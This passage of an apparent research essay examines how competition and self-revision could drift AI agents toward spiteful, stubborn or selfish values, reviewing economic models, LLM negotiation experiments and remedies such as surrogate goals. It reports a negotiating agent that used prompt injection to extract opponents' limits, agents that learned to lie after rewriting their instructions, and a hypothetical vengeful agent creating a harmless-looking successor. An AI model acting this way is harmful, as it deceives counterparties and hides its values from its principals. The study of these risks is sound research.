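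As this happens, the goal each owner gives its first manager gets closer to plain profit, while the firms' behaviour moves further from what would maximize profit. The owners' instructions therefore look increasingly harmless, and anyone who checked only those instructions would miss the problem.

These chains differ from generations of agents because only the last managers compete, and they do so once, but the pattern is similar. Ünver (1995), in *Delegation in a duopolistic differentiated goods market with Cournot competition*, found that output also rises toward a limit when the two firms' products are not identical. The exception is again price competition, where longer chains help the firms. *Delegation in a duopolistic differentiated goods market with Bertrand competition* (1995) considers chains of up to five managers and reports that profits rise with each added manager. It conjectures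 that very long chains would lead the firms to collude without an agreement.

### Stubborn agents that choose their successors

Stubbornness builds up differently. In the $100 split, where stubborn agents insist on $80, companies switch back to flexible agents once more than 60% of agents are stubborn. When 80% are stubborn, for example, a stubborn agent averages $16 per meeting and a flexible one averages $26.

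A stubborn agent that chose its own successor would never choose a flexible one, because a flexible successor would earn $20 from some meetings and $50 from others, and the stubborn agent considers both outcomes worse than no deal. Flexible agents care only about money, so they would choose stubborn successors whenever the stubborn share was below 60%. If a fashion or a faulty update pushed the share to 80%, it would stay there, even though each company with a stubborn agent could gain $10 per meeting by replacing it with a flexible one.

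Losses from bargaining between hawkish agents therefore limit stubbornness only as long as companies respond to those losses. Agents that have come to prefer deadlock don't respond to them, which strengthens the third premise of the drift argument.

### How the principals lose

The fifth premise is that the original principals end up worse off. They can get worse deals, be left with harsh agents after the bargaining ends, and have agents that care less about what the principals wanted. These losses need not occur together.

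The table above shows the deals getting worse, with each company's earnings falling by more than half in four generations. The result extends beyond the cluster. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), when everyone in a group is equally altruistic or spiteful and the equilibrium is stable, more altruism can't reduce the group's total payoff. More spite shared by everyone therefore can't raise the total, though it might leave it unchanged, as when two mildly spiteful agents divide a fixed sum.

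Harsh values can keep doing damage in work where they were never useful. Suppose both companies move their fourth-generation agents from the cluster to the joint treatment. With a weight of −0.72 on each side, the agents do about 6.5 units of work each and the companies earn 56.6 each, compared with 64 each if the agents were selfish. The fourth-generation agent would also pay up to 72 cents of its company's money to cost the rival a dollar, whether or not anyone was watching. A company could avoid this by using each agent for only one job, but general-purpose agents are attractive because they can do many jobs.

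The remaining loss can occur even if the agent is pleasant to deal with and gets good terms. The drug company may want patients to receive the treatment as well as to make money. If each redesign gives a little more weight to whatever impresses the other side, the agent may end up giving hardly any weight to patients. The same happens to paperclips in the story by Miller and colleagues, where a machine gives them half the weight in its values, then a third, and only a small percentage after competing with thousands of peers.

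That story also shows when the fifth premise fails. The machine's original goal would eventually have led it to turn its builders into paperclips, but it had lost that goal by the time it was able to do so. Drift hurts the original principals only to the extent that the first agent's goals were close to their own. People whose first agent had the wrong goals could benefit from drift.

### When a hawkish agent serves its principal

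Principals might reasonably want AI agents harsher than themselves, just as people hire lawyers who are tougher than they are. The first company in the cluster gained from a visibly spiteful agent, but only while its rival's agent was selfish. *Delegation and Product Differentiation* (1993) similarly finds that when firms compete over quantities, handing control to managers is profitable for shareholders provided that the rival firm maximizes profit.

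The order of moves also matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, analyse firms that choose their quantities one after another. Every firm except the first to move delegates to a manager, and the later a firm moves, the more it earns.

In the cluster example, moving last can be an advantage. If both agents are selfish, the first company's agent books 6 units and the second company's agent then books 3, so the companies earn 18 and 9. If the second company's agent instead has a visible weight of −1, it will book 6 units however many the first agent books. The first agent's best choice is then to book 3, and the companies earn 9 and 18. The first company would gain little from a spiteful agent of its own, because it can already commit itself by booking first.

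A principal also has to keep control over the choice of its agents' successors. When the first company's agents chose their own successors, the company was ahead for only one generation, even against a rival that stayed selfish forever. By the second generation it was back to 16, and by the third it was worse off than at the start. If it had chosen the successors itself, it could have gone on earning 18.

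Vengefulness could serve a principal longer than other values, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If no one ever attacks, neither the company nor the agent has a reason to change the agent.

An agent can be so vengeful that it would rather be attacked than left alone. If a rival in the online marketplace attacks and the agent retaliates, the agent's company loses 14 and the rival ends up 5 worse off. By the formula given earlier for vengefulness, U = x − vwy, this is worth 5v − 14 to the agent, compared with zero if the rival leaves it alone, so attack is the better outcome for the agent when v is above 2.8. Given the choice, such an agent would build a successor that was just as vengeful but looked harmless, and its company would lose 14 every time a rival was fooled into attacking.

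## Experiments with language-model agents

In the models so far, an agent's spite is a number and its rival responds to it optimally. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a similar contest between real systems, in which people choose their AI agents' goals and the agents then bargain. They warn that this freedom could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which much of the surplus is lost, but they raise this as a question for economists and don't test it.

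Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Experiments with language models can show whether harsh negotiators do better, and how agents change when they rewrite their own instructions or when successful agents multiply.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. In the final round, each agent faced all the others in three scenarios. One was the sale of a chair, where a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. The other two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.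 Agents could always walk away. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on one's own interests). The table shows how each trait was related to the results. Its last two rows cover only the lease and the job offer.

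| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of talks that ended in a deal | higher | no clear difference |
| Own gain from each completed deal | lower | higher |
| Joint value of each completed deal | no clear difference | lower |
| Own gain over all talks, including failures | higher | no clear difference |

Warm agents got worse terms but did better overall because they failed to reach a deal less often. As a hypothetical example, an agent that closes 80 out of 100 deals at 50 points each collects 4,000 points, while one that closes 60 at 60 points each collects 3,600. Anyone who looked only at completed deals would pick the second agent.

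The journal version of the study appeared in 2026. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) write that the study covered more than 180,000 negotiations. They report that warmth was associated with better outcomes on all the key measures, and that dominance was especially effective for claiming value.

These results count against the idea that harshness generally wins, but they don't test the first premise of the drift argument, that *visible* hawkish values win better terms. Agents couldn't read each other's instructions, so no agent could use its instructions as a commitment. Dominance also differs from the hawkish values defined earlier. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions, which a purely selfish negotiator might do too. Because the participants wrote their own instructions, the warm instructions may have differed from the cold ones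 in other ways that affected the results.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing what they were prepared to offer. When an opponent then offered less than that, it asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. The overall winner planned at length before each negotiation and kept its plans hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its talks, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and was among the agents that opponents rated most highly.

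A company that kept whichever agent claimed the most would have chosen the trickster. The competition ranked it lower because the organizers also scored agents on how their opponents felt about the negotiation. As in the computing cluster, the kind of agent that spreads depends on how its builders measure success.

### When harshness ends in deadlock

An agent's personality can make it harsh in a way that has little to do with getting a good price. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gave bargaining agents a disagreeable personality. Disagreeable agents based on GPT-4o moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for ordinary agents. But they accepted an offer in only 1% of runs, compared with 37% for ordinary agents.

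To test whether the disagreeable personality simply worked like an order to refuse, the experimenters told some agents to keep making proposals but never accept a deal. The two groups behaved differently, though neither closed many deals. With Claude, for example, disagreeable agents moved off their opening offer in 36% of runs, while agents given the order never did.

Vaccaro and Curhan describe agreeableness as closely related to warmth, so the results of the two experiments are consistent. Agents lost deals when they lacked warmth, but not when they were merely assertive.

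A stubborn agent's results also depend on which agent it bargains with. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two agents try to schedule a meeting. The first scores 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for another acceptable time, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no agreement. Under ordinary conditions, it gave up its preferred time in nearly every run, and the two agreed on a time that suited both. It did so in only 19–38% of runs when it tried to persuade the other agent, and in 1–3% when it tried to coerce the other agent.

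Talks failed in 2,062 runs, and in all of them the first agent held out for its preferred time to the end. Whether the other agent gave in depended on its underlying model. Under this scoring, an agent that never moves beats one that always settles for 0.5 only if the other side gives in more than half the time. In the $100 split, agents that insisted on $80 likewise made all their money from flexible agents.

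There is some evidence that today's agents are flexible to begin with. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment in which groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. In another study they cite, on supply chains, language models were more likely than people to reach a deal. If this is typical, the first company to deploy a stubborn agent would face many rivals willing to give way.

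Language models can also be harsh when instructed to be. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six agents negotiate over a building project. In some games one agent was told to be greedy, and in others one was told to sabotage the talks, partly by isolating another party. The researchers modelled the saboteur as putting a negative weight on its victim's score, which makes it spiteful in the sense used here. Greedy agents could change how the compromising agents behaved, sometimes to the greedy agents' benefit, and a saboteur could assemble a coalition against its victim. However, the other agents were not told about these instructions, and the models used, such as GPT-4, are now obsolete.

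### Knowing a rival's goals without using them

In theory, visible spite helps an agent because its rival sees the spite and backs down. Current language models may be better at noticing a rival's spite than at backing down in response. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what their negotiating partner wanted. The agents took this into account early and accurately in their written reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. They often responded to what the partner valued without securing something they valued themselves. Spite would gain an agent nothing if its rival noticed it but didn't change its behavior, like the agent in the computing cluster that always booked 4 units.

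Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, and less on how much each side cared about the issues. A company facing such agents would benefit from opening with a high demand. It wouldn't have to change its own agent's values to do this, since a selfish agent can also open with a high demand.

This may change as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models in supply-chain bargaining with a benchmark of perfectly rational negotiators. It concludes that a model's capability determines how much of the available gain the agents realize and how reliably they avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. A more capable agent might also be better at recognizing when a rival won't concede, which would make commitments, and the hawkish values that create them, more effective.

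### One round of self-revision

In the experiments above, people decided how the agents should behave. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own instructions after competing for a contract. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and private descriptions of what two rival bidders could really do. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' public statements alone. It also served as an auditor that saw the private descriptions and counted the lies. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, played the bidders.

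When each bidder made a single proposal and the instructions didn't mention deception, agents lied at least once in 84–94% of sessions, depending on the model. Explicit permission to deceive raised the range to 90–98%, but no model won more than 12% of its bids in either condition.

In the next stage, an agent reviewed a finished session, including its opponent's moves, and rewrote its instructions. Some agents did this without guidance, while others were steered towards honesty or deception. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the revision, and it told more lies per session. GPT-5's win rate reached 46%. Ying and colleagues report that agents without guidance drifted towards deception. Deceptive strategies also worked in new scenarios, where honest ones often failed.

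The experiment by Ying and colleagues can't establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. They let each agent revise its instructions only once, to avoid the complications of long-term drift, and there was no population in which a rare honest agent could try to displace the liars. Most sessions contained lies before any revision, so the change was more in how well the lies worked than in whether agents told them.

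The experiment supports part of the second premise, that agents will adopt whatever wins. The agents worked out how to lie better by themselves, without anyone having to select the better liars. Each contract had only one winner, and this kind of scoring rewards spite most strongly. But lying about its own abilities is a way for an agent to win business, and doesn't make it more willing to give up a gain or to hurt a rival at its own expense.

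### A hundred rounds of farming

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) followed agents for much longer. In his simulation, language-model agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. A barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more are more likely to win new farms, so giving beer to humans slows an agent's growth.

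Every agent has a constitution, a short list of written principles that it consults for each decision. The simplest one, which Chassang calls altruist, has two: return at least half of the beer to humans, and avoid rotten seeds. Each run starts with 100 farms that share the same constitution and lasts 100 rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. Each farm chooses between two kinds of seed. Yields differ from farm to farm, so an agent has to learn which seeds are good.
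2. Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each agent learns about its partner's constitution and then approves or rejects the trade. If either rejects it, neither farm makes any beer.
3. Each agent divides its beer between humans and expansion.
4. Each agent revises its constitution in the light of what happened. There is also a 25% chance that one principle, picked at random, is replaced with a new one based only on the farm's latest results.
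5. Forty farms die, and new ones replace them. A new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that won it.

The constitution is also the agent's only memory. It can hold at most ten principles of up to 50 words each, so recording what the agent learns about seeds leaves less room for its duties to humans.

The main text describes agents as seeing their partner's constitution, but an appendix describes a structured summary of whether the partner promises to share with humans, how much, and whether it is selective about its own trading partners. Either way, agents can edit their principles, and others can react to the result. This experiment comes closer than the others to the conditions of the drift argument.

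Chassang compared four starting constitutions. The enforcer's adds a third principle to the altruist's two: reject any partner that doesn't promise at least 40% to humans. The norm enforcer also rejects partners that lack similar rules for rejecting others, including a rule like this one. The pragmatic norm enforcer applies these rules more or less strictly depending on how generous the other farms are. Each constitution had ten runs, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions.

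| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

All four groups started with a rule to give away half. The altruists' giving fell quickly. Enforcement slowed the decline, but in the last 20 rounds the altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers all gave away only about 6%.

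Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers but barely more beer, because they turned down so many trades. They produced 23% less beer than the altruists. Pragmatic norm enforcers rejected about as many trades as norm enforcers did, but gave humans about 25% more beer.

### Why strict enforcement breaks down

Chassang explains these results with a simpler model in which each farm has a fixed type. A population of altruists is easy to invade. A farm that stops sharing can still trade with everyone, and it invests all its beer, so it grows faster than the rest.

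Enforcers refuse to trade with such a farm, but they don't check whether their partners follow the rule about partners too. A farm that keeps sharing but drops that rule therefore does just as well as the enforcers. Farms like this can become common by chance, and selfish farms then have someone to trade with again. Adding a rule that checks for the first one doesn't solve the problem, because nobody enforces the last rule, however many are added.

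The norm enforcer's rule refers to itself, so a farm that abandons any part of the constitution, including that rule, loses all its norm-enforcing partners. While farms that do this are rare, they have almost no other partners. Chassang proves that a large population of norm enforcers can therefore drive out any rare newcomer.

His simulated norm enforcers declined anyway, and he traces this to what happens when newcomers stop being rare. Suppose norm enforcers give half their beer to humans, and a fraction u of the population is selfish. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so a norm enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests half of what it makes. A selfish farm finds one with probability u and invests everything. Their average investments are

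norm enforcer: (1 − u)/2
selfish: u.

These are equal when u is one third. If a run of bad luck or bad revisions makes more than a third of the farms selfish, the selfish ones take over. Norm enforcers would then have to make up more than two thirds of the population to take over again.

This difference determines which type dominates in the long run. Suppose a population has ten farms, one farm is replaced at a time, and changes of type are very rare. By Chassang's formulas, a single selfish farm among norm enforcers then has about a 1 in 38 chance of eventually taking over, while a single norm enforcer among selfish farms has a 1 in 19,683 chance. The population therefore consists of selfish farms nearly all the time, and the imbalance gets worse as the population grows.

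Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid the trap by not insisting on their principles when they are outnumbered. While they are a minority, they trade with anyone and keep all their beer. They can start to refuse outsiders once they are a majority, and they start to share once they are a large majority. If they eventually give away half their beer, they must not start sharing until they make up at least two thirds of the population. Under these rules, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms, whatever the proportion of each type. Chassang proves that if these are the only two types and changes are very rare, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time.

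Humans are worse off for this resilience, because they get nothing from pragmatic farms that are waiting for a majority. The constitution in the simulation is less extreme. It tells the agent to give away 50% if its trading partner is committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. The agent applies all its trading rules if farms gave away more than 40% on average in the previous round, but if they gave away less, it requires only that a partner give something. Sharing still declined under this constitution, but it stayed higher throughout than among either the enforcers or the norm enforcers.

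### How much of the decline is competition?

The ranking of the four constitutions holds up fairly well with other models. Ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave shares of 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the order of the table. Chassang also ran gpt-5-mini once with each of two procedures for replacing principles. The pragmatic constitution came first both times, at about 40%, but under one procedure ordinary enforcers gave away a larger share than norm enforcers.

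The speed of the decline is less informative, because Chassang chose high rates of death and replacement to make evolution fast enough to simulate cheaply. Each of the ten slots has a 2.5% chance of being randomly replaced in each round, so a principle has only about an 8% chance of escaping random replacement for 100 rounds. A rule about sharing could therefore disappear even if farms never competed.

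Competition clearly has some effect, since the trading rules changed the results so much. But no treatment assigns new farms to parents at random, regardless of how much each parent has invested. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from generous farms being outcompeted and how much from farms rewriting their own principles.

### Selfish rather than spiteful

Chassang's farms gradually became more selfish. Even late in a run, many constitutions still mentioned humans or required some sharing, but the commitments had weakened, become conditional, or given way to advice about growth and seeds. This fits the fifth premise of the drift argument, that the original principals lose, better than it fits the claim that agents become hawkish. Humans received less because agents cared less about them, as in the story of the machine that cared less and less about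 paperclips.

The design also gives spite little chance to develop. A farm can hurt another only by refusing to trade, which leaves both without beer. Refusing would also bring no competitive advantage, because barley farms compete for new land with other barley farms but trade only with hop farms. In the computing cluster, by contrast, spite was worthwhile because the agent that suffered from overbooking was also the one that retreated.

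Refusing trades was the one hawkish trait that survived. Farms were still rejecting a significant share of trades at the end of the runs, when they had almost stopped giving beer to humans. Chassang calls this intriguing and suggests that the habit of refusing lasts longer than the generosity it was meant to protect. His theory doesn't predict it, since a farm that refuses trades in a selfish population only slows its own growth. Agents may have relaxed their own commitments sooner than their demands on others, so that more and more partners failed to meet those demands.

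Whatever the cause, these farms were giving up profitable deals because of a rule that no longer did humans much good. The same could happen to an AI agent instructed to walk away from unfair suppliers. After enough revisions, it might still walk away often but have lost most of its concern for fairness.

### Unlearning good conduct

Chassang's agents forgot their principles partly because their memory had so little room for them. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse how memory affects whether good conduct lasts. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two choices, the copies of the agent that made that choice multiply, and the others disappear.

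An environment that rewards only the task favours agents that always pursue it, but a line made up entirely of such agents dies out the first time a new environment rewards conduct instead. Suppose pursuing the task is the right choice in 80% of generations and obeying a conduct rule is right in the other 20%. An agent that always pursues the task is right most often, but the line that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule, even though each copy is then right only 68% of the time.

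Selection therefore stops short of the kind of extreme it reached among Miller and colleagues' hyper-competitive machines if the environment sometimes harms every copy of the most extreme agents at once. A market could have this effect if ruthless agents prospered for years but occasionally lost all their customers.

Agents in the model can also learn from experience by counting which choice was rewarded in each situation. If an agent has seen conduct rewarded 100 times and then enters a training environment that rewards only the task, it will choose the task about 20% of the time after 25 rounds and will prefer it after about 100. An agent that remembers only its last 20 experiences will prefer the task after 11 rounds.

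Brennan and colleagues reach the same conclusions in their general analysis. Long experience makes good conduct harder to reverse, but violations can begin before an agent's main tendency changes. A limited memory makes the agent more vulnerable. An agent that learned fair dealing from people could lose it in a simulated market that rewarded only profit. But the supporting experiments use small neural networks, and Brennan and colleagues only propose an experiment with language models.

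### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments both lets agents edit values that their rivals can see and measures whether the agents become spiteful. In the negotiation studies, people or experimenters choose the agents' styles, and the agents can't inspect one another. Ying and colleagues let agents rewrite themselves, but they measure lying. Chassang comes closest, since his agents' principles are visible, inherited and open to revision, but he measures generosity to humans.

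His method would need only a few changes. The agents could book capacity in the shared computing cluster instead of running farms, so that each could gain by making its rival back down. Constitutions would be visible in some populations and hidden in others. At the end, each agent would get a secret chance to harm a stranger for no gain, to test which agents had become spiteful.

The theory predicts that agents with visible constitutions will become spiteful in the cluster, but kinder if they work together on the combined treatment instead. It predicts neither change for agents with hidden constitutions. If the agents with visible constitutions stayed selfish in the cluster, one reason might be that language models can know what a rival wants without acting on it, as Cosentino and colleagues found. Repeating the experiment with more capable models would show whether that was the cause.

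## Ways to reduce the pressure, and their costs

A company that wants a firm negotiator can restrict what its agent may do instead of making the agent value firmness. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, list familiar ways of doing this. People sign contracts that penalize them for backing out, post bonds that they forfeit if they break their word, put assets in escrow, or trade through platforms that impose rules on both sides.

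In the patent case, the first company could keep its original agent, which cares only about the company's money, and run it inside a program that blocks any deal under $10 million. The rival would face the same choice as before. When the talks ended, the restriction would lapse and the agent's values would be unchanged. It would carry no harshness into its next job and pass none on to a successor, so the fourth premise of the drift argument would fail. The third premise would be unaffected, because two programs with incompatible minimums deadlock just as two intransigent agents do.

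The company also gives up flexibility. If the combined treatment turned out to be worth $10.5 million instead of $13 million, the program would block every deal that the rival could accept. In the computing cluster, a company could order its agent to book 6 units whatever happened. A selfish rival would book 3, and the company would earn 18, slightly more than it would with a visibly spiteful agent with a weight of −1/3. But if demand for computing rose, so that m was 20 instead of 12, the agent would still book 6, the rival would book 7, and the company would earn 42. A selfish agent would have earned about 44 and the spiteful one 48, because both would have adjusted their bookings.

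A better rule would be to book half of m, which earns 50 in the busier cluster, but both companies would then need a measure of m that neither could dispute. Fixed rules therefore suit bargains whose terms the parties can foresee. A company whose agents face more varied work has more reason to build firmness into those agents' values.

### A tool that loses its users

Rules can make an agent's promises credible as well as its demands. Ao and Wu study what they call "moral AI", a tool that acts for a person and cannot betray the other side. People are paired at random for a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, two cooperators get 3 each, two betrayers get 1 each, and someone who betrays a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

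Some people in the model are selfish and always prefer to betray. The others are conditional cooperators. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 more to them than its material payoff, so they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates. Nobody can see who is who, so without the tool, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40%, everyone betrays and gets 1.

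If people can choose between moral AI and an unrestricted AI, and each sees the other's choice before acting, Ao and Wu's formula has 70% of the conditional cooperators adopting moral AI. The rest choose the unrestricted AI but cooperate when they meet a moral AI, because they know it won't betray them. Selfish people also choose the unrestricted AI, and they betray moral AI. Conditional cooperators now average about 1.31 and selfish people 2.12. Both do better than before, but selfish people gain more.

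If the preferences that earn more also spread, conditional cooperators become rarer. Fewer of them find the tool worth using, and none use it once their share falls to one sixth. Everyone's payoff then returns to 1, and there are less than half as many conditional cooperators as before.

Poor visibility limits the damage. If people notice the other side's tool only 80% of the time, adoption stops when the share falls to about 21%. A tool that fails to bind its user 10% of the time increases the damage, because adoption continues until the share falls to about 15.5%. Such a tool still reassures others but sometimes lets its user betray them, so it stays attractive for longer, which prolongs selection.

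The result is a theorem about a stylized game, without empirical data. It assumes one-off meetings with random partners, a free tool, human preferences that spread according to material payoffs, and no option to refuse to deal. When people can refuse, Ao and Wu find an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, adopts moral AI and rejects anyone who hasn't. Each person gets a payoff of 3, and selection against conditional cooperators stops. Other equilibria favour the selfish, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. Refusing trade also fell short among Chassang's farms, where it only slowed the decline.

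Promising fair terms is dangerous for a company when the promise binds only its own side. A program that promised fair terms only to agents running the same program would avoid this danger. Ao and Wu cite 2004 work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, which showed that programs able to read one another can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Giving threats a harmless target

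Binding rules don't help a company whose opponent has already committed itself to a threat. In the online marketplace, a vengeful agent demanded $12,000 from a rival and threatened a price war that would cost the rival's company $15,000 and the agent's own company $4,000. If the rival suspects a bluff and pays only 60% of the time, and the agent starts the price war the other 40%, the rival's company loses $13,200 on average and the agent's company gains $5,600.

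Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving such threats a different target. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, meaningless to the principal, that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something the principal cares about. Baumann's own example is a person who comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. In the marketplace it could work like this:

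1. The rival's company makes its agent dislike one more thing, that the extortionist burns $4,000 of its own money. The agent dislikes this exactly as much as it dislikes the price war.
2. The company proves the change to the extortionist before any threat.
3. The extortionist demands $12,000 and threatens to burn $4,000.
4. The agent responds as it would have responded to a threatened price war, so it pays 60% of the time.
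5. When it refuses, the extortionist burns the money and the rival's company loses nothing.

The rival's company now loses only $7,200 on average. The extortionist's company still gains $5,600, so it has no reason to resist the change.

Baumann considers this neutrality important because if the new goal made threats less profitable, the extortionist might punish the company for adopting it by targeting something the company really cared about. A goal that made threats more profitable would lead to more of them. But neutrality is hard to achieve, because the two threats have to remain equally attractive as circumstances change, and a new mine, for example, could make platinum spheres easy to produce. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, adds that a threatener may know things its target doesn't, such as how badly each threat would damage the threatener's reputation.

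With exact neutrality, the extortionist has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to an ordinary one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, mention that a company could create a preference by making its agent slightly less willing to yield to ordinary threats. But an opponent who ignored surrogate goals would then meet an agent that refused more often than its company wanted.

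The extortionist must also believe that the new goal will last, and the company has a motive to drop it. Once refusing is harmless, the company would do best with an agent that always refused. An extortionist that foresaw this would go back to threatening a price war. Baumann notes that the agent itself might also delete the surrogate goal to avoid being threatened through it, or protect the surrogate with another surrogate. He suggests making the agent value its current goals for their own sake, but admits that this could block changes that are desirable for other reasons.

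### Improving the outcome without changing the bargaining

Surrogate goals are one case of a safe Pareto improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine principals who trust their representatives to play a game well but can't predict how it will end. The principals agree to instruct their representatives to avoid some strategies and value the outcomes differently. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) define the idea more broadly for agents that act through programs. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off, whatever programs the players started with, and leaves somebody better off for at least some starting programs.

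The idea is attractive for bargaining because the principals only need to agree that some outcomes are bad for both of them. They don't have to agree on who should get more.

The guarantee in the marketplace depends on the agents treating the new game like the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes, roughly, that players play games with the same structure in the same way, and uses this assumption to study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. An agent that paid 60% of the time when threatened with a price war, but only 20% of the time when threatened with burnt money, would break the assumption.

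In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's construction, "renegotiation", the programs first determine what would have happened, then replace it with an outcome that, for any given pair of agents, is at least as good for both. If two agents both insisted on $80 in the $100 split, for example, a renegotiation provision could give each of them $20 instead of nothing.

The provision can still do harm once companies start choosing their agents with it in mind. When deadlock pays $20, stubborn agents take over completely and average earnings fall from $32 to $20. A provision that makes conflict only a little less damaging can thus encourage the values that cause it. The long-run average rises only if the provision gives each side more than $32. If it gives each side $50, everyone is stubborn but nobody is worse off for it.

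Surrogate goals share part of this weakness. They spare the victim the harm of a threat, but the extortionist still collects just as much, so the company behind it has no less reason to build a vengeful agent.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat two threats alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent business directory tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the directory threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The experimenters sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

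Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but two other methods did much better. The first was fine-tuning (further training on examples). The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with the responses it had given to ordinary ones. The second method used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because the model might be less likely to give in if the prompt showed that the threat was harmless to its user, which would defeat the purpose of the surrogate goal.

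Oesterheld and colleagues also wanted the models to ignore burning money when nobody was making a threat. They wrote 1,216 such situations to test this. The three-prompt method changed the probability of preventing the fire by roughly 1–5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The three-prompt method also barely affected ordinary performance, so the researchers favour it overall.

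These results show that developers can build the required behaviour into models, at least older ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They don't show that surrogate goals deflect threats, because no opposing agent chose which threat to make. The experimenters also had to adjust the instructions before testing, because some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

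Real negotiations would also complicate the rewriting step. An owner threatened with negative advertisements might respond by running positive ones, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

### Training agents to be less spiteful

The remedies described so far don't change an agent's attitude to its rival. Macé and colleagues propose changing the training that might make it spiteful. Their simplest proposal is to select agents by how well they do rather than by how far they beat others. In the cluster example, scoring agents by their margin over the rival left both companies with nothing, whereas scoring them by earnings would leave each company with 16 if the agents couldn't see each other's values.

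If the agents can see each other's values, however, selection by earnings still leads to a spite weight of −1/3. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. Under the formula for choosing successors in the cluster, both developers would have to add half of the rival's earnings to an agent's score for the best agent to be selfish rather than spiteful. The researchers also suggest removing tasks in which one side backs down when the other pushes harder. But such tasks resemble agents' real work, and removing them all might produce an agent that is bad at sharing a cluster.

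Zero-sum games raise a similar problem. Macé and colleagues would replace them with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm. They make an exception where this would interfere with safety methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth.

To stop agents from learning vengefulness by imitation, developers could filter their training data and tell the people who provide examples how to behave in conflicts. An agent that never retaliates invites attacks, so the filter would have to separate useful punishment from spite, perhaps by examining the reasoning behind it. Macé and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop tests that can do this. They also propose searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful behaviour there, which could expose excessive punishments that ordinary training never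 triggers.

It is uncertain whether any of this would shape a system's lasting goals. Macé and colleagues think that reducing spite matters most if developers otherwise fail to give an AI system the goals they intended. They consider two accounts of how the system might then acquire its goals:

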